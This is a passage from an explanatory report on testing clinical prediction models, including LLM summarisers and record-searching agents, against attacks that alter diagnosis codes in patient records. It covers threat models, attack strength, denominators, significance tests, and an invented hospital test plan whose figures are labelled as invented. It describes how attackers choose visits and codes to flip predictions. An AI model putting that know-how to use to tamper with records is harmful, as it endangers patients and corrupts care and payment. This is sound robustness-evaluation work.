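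Pretraining on medical data may not make a model harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) tested components that turn medical images into discrete symbols, and found that medical pretraining did not make them robust. The damage from the same altered image also depended on how the rest of the system used the symbols. These attacks made tiny changes to pixels, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that swap codes in patient records.

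Gao and colleagues also tested a setup in which a language model, Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B, summarises the patient's history and a smaller text model predicts from the summary. The summary could omit a swapped code or make it more prominent. In one published case, the summary rated a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer as moderate and cited a blocked bile duct and cholangitis (inflammation of the bile ducts). Replacing the codes for those two conditions might remove most of the reason for the rating.

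There is more evidence on how language models handle ordinary noise. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of questions about hospital records that AI agents answer by searching a database. One question in each pair has an answer in the records, while the other changes one condition so that the records no longer support any answer. The agent has to recognise this and show why. For example, an agent asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 should find that there was none, instead of reporting a dose given an hour earlier.

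Average success across seven large models fell from 62.2% on the clean questions to 37.9% on the noisy ones. Good results on clean questions didn't guarantee good results on noisy ones:

| Model | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |

Training models helped far more than instructing them to check the evidence. The instructions changed the large models' scores on noisy questions by −0.5 to +6.1 points, while reinforcement learning raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 5.9% to 62.6%.

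Qiao and colleagues tested the effect of noise rather than attacks. They changed the questions, left the records intact, and didn't search for the changes most likely to cause a mistake. Their agents also looked up facts instead of predicting disease, so the drop of 24 points isn't comparable with MedAttacker's success rates. The training makes agents better at checking each claim against the record, but this might not help against tampering, because an agent that checks carefully will find evidence for a false diagnosis that an attacker has put in the record.

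## How should the limits be chosen and the results reported?

A robustness test has a clear meaning only if its designers first state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this statement a threat model and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. The claim that a model "withstands five code changes" has this problem until the developer states which visits the attacker could reach, which codes they could change and how many queries they could make.

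US regulators recognise the threat but leave these details to developers. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that covers threats such as poisoned training data, according to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. According to another law firm's article, Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, FDA guidance also names evasion as a risk. The article also describes AAMI CR515:2025, which lists 15 types of threat to medical devices that use machine learning, including inputs crafted to cause wrong predictions.

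The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts finishing the AI guidance on its "B-list" of topics. The agency's broader *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) became final in February and recommends what manufacturers should document before they market a device. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that these recommendations are non-binding. None of these documents appears to set a number of visits or codes, and they usually wouldn't cover an insurer's payment model because it isn't a medical device.

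*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes that every clinical AI system publish an "Adversarial Robustness Map" of the conditions under which it fails. For a model that reads patient records, the map could be a table of attack success rates under different limits.

### From an attacker to a set of runs

A team can derive the limits and the runs in this order:

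1. Name the attacker and the error they want, such as a higher risk score that brings a larger payment.
2. List the visits and codes this attacker can change, using account permissions, edit logs and the provider named on each visit.
3. Set the query limit from the way the attacker would reach the model.
4. Choose a plausibility rule, and have medical coders review a sample of altered records.
5. Run several different attacks.
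6. Raise and lower each limit, separately and together.
7. Remove the limits, and report that result beside the limited one.

Chang and colleagues point out that attackers can also cooperate. If a clinician can edit four visits and a billing coder can edit ten others, a test of the two working together should allow edits to all 14.

The query limit needs particular care. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000, and that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. But *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* acknowledges that its own white-box tests may overestimate the risk. A team can test both an attacker held to the query limit that the scoring software enforces and an insider with a copy of the model.

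### Twenty visits can be half a record or all of it

A cap stated only as a count restricts some patients' attackers and not others'.

| Visits in the record | Open under a cap of 20 | Share open | Open under a cap of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 100% | 6 |
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 50 |

Every patient in the kidney injury data of Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues has five visits, so a cap of 20 visits would not restrict an attacker there. A limit set only as a share of visits can also mislead, because half of a 100-visit record is more than most clinicians could edit. Researchers should therefore state both the number and the share of visits an attacker can reach, and report success rates separately for short and long records.

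The share of codes the attacker can reach also matters. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues give an example of a patient whose last visit is 20% of the visits but holds 77% of the codes. An attacker limited to that visit could reach most of the record.

### Recent, old and random visits

An attacker who can reach the newest ten visits may do more damage than one who can reach the oldest ten, since the attacks by Sun and colleagues and by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues both favoured recent entries.

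In the second of these attacks, the last of the five visits received 63% of the added codes, while each of the other four received between 8% and 11%. The last visit received 75% of the added drugs but only 38% of the added diagnoses.

A test should let the attacker edit the newest visits, the oldest visits and a random selection in separate runs, with the same number of visits each time. The run on the newest visits shows what a clinician now treating the patient could do, and the run on the oldest shows the risk from someone who edits archived records. The random selection gives a baseline for the effect of the number of visits, regardless of their age. It should be drawn several times, because a single draw may include the visit that decides the prediction.

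### A weak attack proves little

A low attack success rate can come from a robust model or from a poor search for attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that results on the usual image benchmark don't show which is the cause.

In Ye and colleagues' tests on the heart failure data, for example, TextBugger flipped the SAnD model's predictions for four of 1,848 patients, or 0.2%. A team that ran only TextBugger might have called the model almost perfectly robust. But MedAttacker flipped 64 under the same limits. Even random substitutions flipped seven, which shows that TextBugger's search was failing on this model.

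Tight limits make a poor search more likely to fail, because they leave fewer successful changes to find. They can also make a fragile model look safe by keeping the attacker from the visits that matter to its prediction. To find out which explains a failed attack, a team needs to strengthen the search while keeping the limits fixed, then relax the limits while keeping the search fixed.

Scionis and colleagues combine attacks by taking the best result for each input. Suppose a model labels 800 patients correctly, one attack flips the predictions for 130 of them, and another does so for 120, with 85 patients in common. The combined attack flips 165, or 20.6%, compared with 16.3% for the better attack alone. It also uses both attacks' queries, so the report must give the total. In one group of their image tests, an ensemble matched or beat the standard set of attacks on 8 of 13 models with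 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that carry over to patient records:

- Doubling the number of search steps shouldn't raise the success rate. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- A larger budget should never lower the success rate.
- With no limits at all, the attack should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the whole record with that of a patient who has the opposite label. This check requires dropping the category rule, since swaps within categories may never flip some patients.
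- A white-box attack should do better than a black-box one. MedAttacker's win over LAVA on the dementia data fails this check, so the next step would be to examine the patients whom only MedAttacker flipped.

Comparing two models at a single budget can also be misleading. Suppose one change flips 4% of model A's predictions and 10% of model B's, but five changes flip 30% of A's and 20% of B's. Model A seems more robust than B when tested with one change, but less robust when tested with five. Scionis and colleagues found such reversals among image defences. When they varied the size of the change, 17 defences moved by at least five places in one ranking.

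They avoid choosing a budget by finding the smallest change that flips each input. The share of predictions that stay correct at budget ε is then

ρ(ε) = (number of patients with d > ε) / (number of patients),

where d is the smallest number of changes found for a patient, and d = 0 if the model was already wrong. The curve starts at the model's normal accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Because the search may miss a smaller change, the true curve may lie lower.

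### What to divide by

Ye and colleagues' rate of 23.05% for HiTANet comes from 426 flipped predictions among all 1,848 test patients. If the model was 80% accurate, it labeled about 1,478 patients correctly, and the attack flipped 28.8% of them. If it was 90% accurate, the attack flipped 25.6% of the patients it labeled correctly.

The choice of denominator doesn't affect which of two attacks does better on the same model, but it can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two models are each tested on 1,000 patients.

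| | Correct before attack | Flipped | Share of all patients | Share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 900 | 180 | 18% | 20% |
| Model Y | 600 | 150 | 15% | 25% |

Model Y appears more robust if the researchers divide the number of flips by the number of patients, but only because it had fewer correct predictions to flip. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack must start from a correct prediction. Publishing all three counts (patients, correct predictions and flips) lets readers calculate the rate per patient or per correct prediction.

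The number of attempts also changes what a success rate means. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a comparison of two attacks on language models. One attack was judged on a single response, while the other was judged on the best of 392. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%.

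MedAttacker draws positions at random, so repeating the attack can raise its chance of success. If one run has a 20% chance of flipping a patient's prediction, five independent runs have a 67% chance of flipping it at least once. A fair comparison gives each attack the same number of queries and runs.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

On the kidney disease data, MedAttacker's average success rate was 14.55% and PWWS's was 14.33%, a lead of 0.2 points. For a single rate p measured on n patients, the 95% margin of error is about

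1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.1455 and n = 1,686, this gives a margin of 1.7 points, eight times the lead. The margin describes how much the rate would vary with a different sample of patients. It is too crude for comparing two attacks because both were run on the same patients, and some patients' predictions are easy for any attack to flip.

McNemar's test uses this pairing. It ignores patients whom both attacks flipped and patients whom neither flipped. If b patients were flipped only by MedAttacker and c only by PWWS, the test calculates

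(b − c)² / (b + c).

If two attacks are equally good, McNemar's test statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Against HiTANet on kidney disease, MedAttacker flipped the predictions for 369 patients and PWWS flipped them for 332. The statistic depends on how many patients' predictions both attacks flipped, which the published totals don't show.

| On both lists | MedAttacker only | PWWS only | Test result |
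|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 69 | 32 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 269 | 232 | 2.7 |

MedAttacker's lead on HiTANet passes the 5% threshold only if at least 173 patients are on both lists. An overlap that large seems likely, because both attacks used the same kind of substitutes on the same model.

MedAttacker's average lead of 0.2 points is much weaker. It flipped only 11 more predictions than PWWS across three models, and PWWS flipped more on two of them. Even if the two attacks' successes overlapped as much as possible, 37 results would be successes for MedAttacker alone and 26 for PWWS alone. If these 63 results are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

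Those results aren't independent, because each patient appears once per model. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by keeping all of each patient's results together. It draws 1,686 patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lead. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the leads gives the plausible range. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) used a paired bootstrap with 1,000 resamples to compare text classifiers.

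Both tests need one row per patient, with the true outcome, the original prediction and the result of each attack on each model. The row doesn't need to include diagnoses. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged their results in this much detail. Repeated runs with different random seeds are also necessary, because resampling patients doesn't measure how much the results of a random search vary between runs.

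### Missed patients and false alarms

A single success rate combines two kinds of error with different consequences. When an attack flips a prediction from 1 to 0, the model misses a patient who will become ill and may then go without treatment. A flip from 0 to 1 is a false alarm, which can lead to unnecessary tests or, in a payment model, to overpaying the provider.

Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the 426 flips against HiTANet hid future heart failure cases. If their heart failure test set has the same share of future cases as the full dataset, it contains 462, and the attack could have hidden anywhere from none to 92% of them. The true figure is probably well between these extremes, which would have very different consequences for a hospital.

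Averages can hide a vulnerable group in the same way. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which tests medical language models, treats variance and the lowest scores as the main signs of clinical risk. For patient records, a team could report the worst result by age group and record length, with margins of error, since a small group can score badly by chance.

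Combining all results into one number makes such weaknesses harder to see. Eniolade had AI agents calculate a Security Posture Score that combines resistance to two evasion attacks, calibration (how well predicted risks match observed rates), and resistance to attacks that reveal whose records were in the training data. Good calibration could therefore offset poor resistance to altered records. Eniolade also takes the score's weights as given, without independent validation.

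A useful report of a robustness test would include:

- the attacker, their aim, and the evidence for what they can reach
- the visit cap as a count and a share, and which visits were open
- the budget, permitted operations, substitute sets and plausibility rule
- every attack and its settings, with the queries allowed and used
- accuracy before the attack, separately for patients who became ill and those who didn't
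- missed patients and false alarms, as counts with their denominators
- results for each limit, for limits raised together, and with no limits
- margins of error, random seeds, patient-level results and code.

Releasing code matters because papers rarely describe every choice. Carlini and colleagues mention one re-examination of published defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. They also warn against following their checklist mechanically, since an ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

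### A plan for an invented hospital

All the facts and figures in this plan are invented. A hospital's model reads diagnosis codes and predicts whether a patient will develop heart failure within a year. The test set has 2,000 patients, of whom 500 develop the disease. The model correctly classifies 350 of these and 1,330 of the other 1,500, for an accuracy of 84%. An average record has 24 visits and 108 codes.

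| Choice | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A records clerk at the hospital | Staff accounts that can edit diagnoses |
| Open visits | The hospital's own, on average 10 of 24 (42%) | Provider named on each visit |
| Budget | 5 changes | Auditors reopen a record after a sixth change |
| Queries | 300 per patient, or 50,000 with a copy of the model | Limit in the scoring software; computing time |
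| Permitted changes | Delete a code, or swap or add one from a category already in the visit | Edits the clerk's account allows |
| Plausibility | No conflict with the code book's exclusion notes | Two coders review altered and original records without knowing which are which |

The team tests five sets of visits in each record: those the clerk can reach, the newest, the oldest, a random selection and all of them. The newest, oldest and random sets are each the same size as the clerk's. The five sets, three limits on code changes (1, 5 and 10) and two query limits give 30 combinations. The team tests attacks that raise the predicted risk and attacks that lower it, because the clerk might want either.

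For budgets of 5 and 10, the team uses greedy search, MedAttacker and FEAT-B. With 50,000 queries, the three attacks share the queries, and a prediction counts as flipped if any attack succeeds. An attacker with 300 queries can't run all three properly, so the team reports the best single attack in that case.

The team can check every possible single change. If each of the 45 codes in the clerk's visits has ten possible substitutes, ten possible additions and one deletion, there are 945 changes per patient. At 120 queries per second, checking these changes for all 1,680 correct predictions takes under four hours.

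The table shows part of the grid and a final run without the limits, in which a white-box attacker can add or remove any code in any visit.

| Open visits (invented results) | Budget | Queries | Missed patients, of 350 | False alarms, of 1,330 | All flips, of 1,680 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's | 1 | All 945 changes | 14 (4%) | 13 (1%) | 27 (1.6%) |
| Clerk's | 5 | 300 | 42 (12%) | 40 (3%) | 82 (4.9%) |
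| Clerk's | 5 | 50,000 | 63 (18%) | 67 (5%) | 130 (7.7%) |
| Clerk's | 10 | 50,000 | 77 (22%) | 80 (6%) | 157 (9.3%) |
| Newest | 5 | 50,000 | 91 (26%) | 93 (7%) | 184 (11.0%) |
| Oldest | 5 | 50,000 | 28 (8%) | 27 (2%) | 55 (3.3%) |
| Random, average of five draws | 5 | 50,000 | 56 (16%) | 53 (4%) | 109 (6.5%) |
| All | 5 | 50,000 | 105 (30%) | 120 (9%) | 225 (13.4%) |
| All | 10 | 50,000 | 140 (40%) | 160 (12%) | 300 (17.9%) |
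| All, any code, white-box | No limit | No limit | 350 (100%) | 1,330 (100%) | 1,680 (100%) |

A clerk with a copy of the model flips 7.7% of the correct predictions overall. More seriously, the attack conceals 18% (plus or minus about four points) of the future heart failure cases that the model had found. The limit of 300 queries reduces the number of missed patients from 63 to 42, so the hospital has good reason to control who can export the model.

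Attacks on the newest visits are more dangerous than attacks on the clerk's visits. In the patient-level log, the predicted label flips for 84 patients in both runs, for 100 only when the newest visits are open to attack, and for 46 only when the clerk's visits are. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 20, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The hospital could therefore start by having someone check new diagnoses that change a patient's predicted label.

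The last row confirms that the attack works when nothing restricts it. This attacker can rewrite a healthy patient's history as a sick one's, so the result doesn't mean that the model is useless. To find a more informative worst case, the team would let the attacker change any code in any visit but allow only one change, then five. Clinicians would then judge which altered records still describe a patient with the same risk as the original.

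The hospital can state that 1,653 of its 1,680 correct predictions withstand any single permitted change in the clerk's visits, because the team tried every such change. For five changes, it can state only that its attacks flipped 130 predictions, because a better search might flip more.
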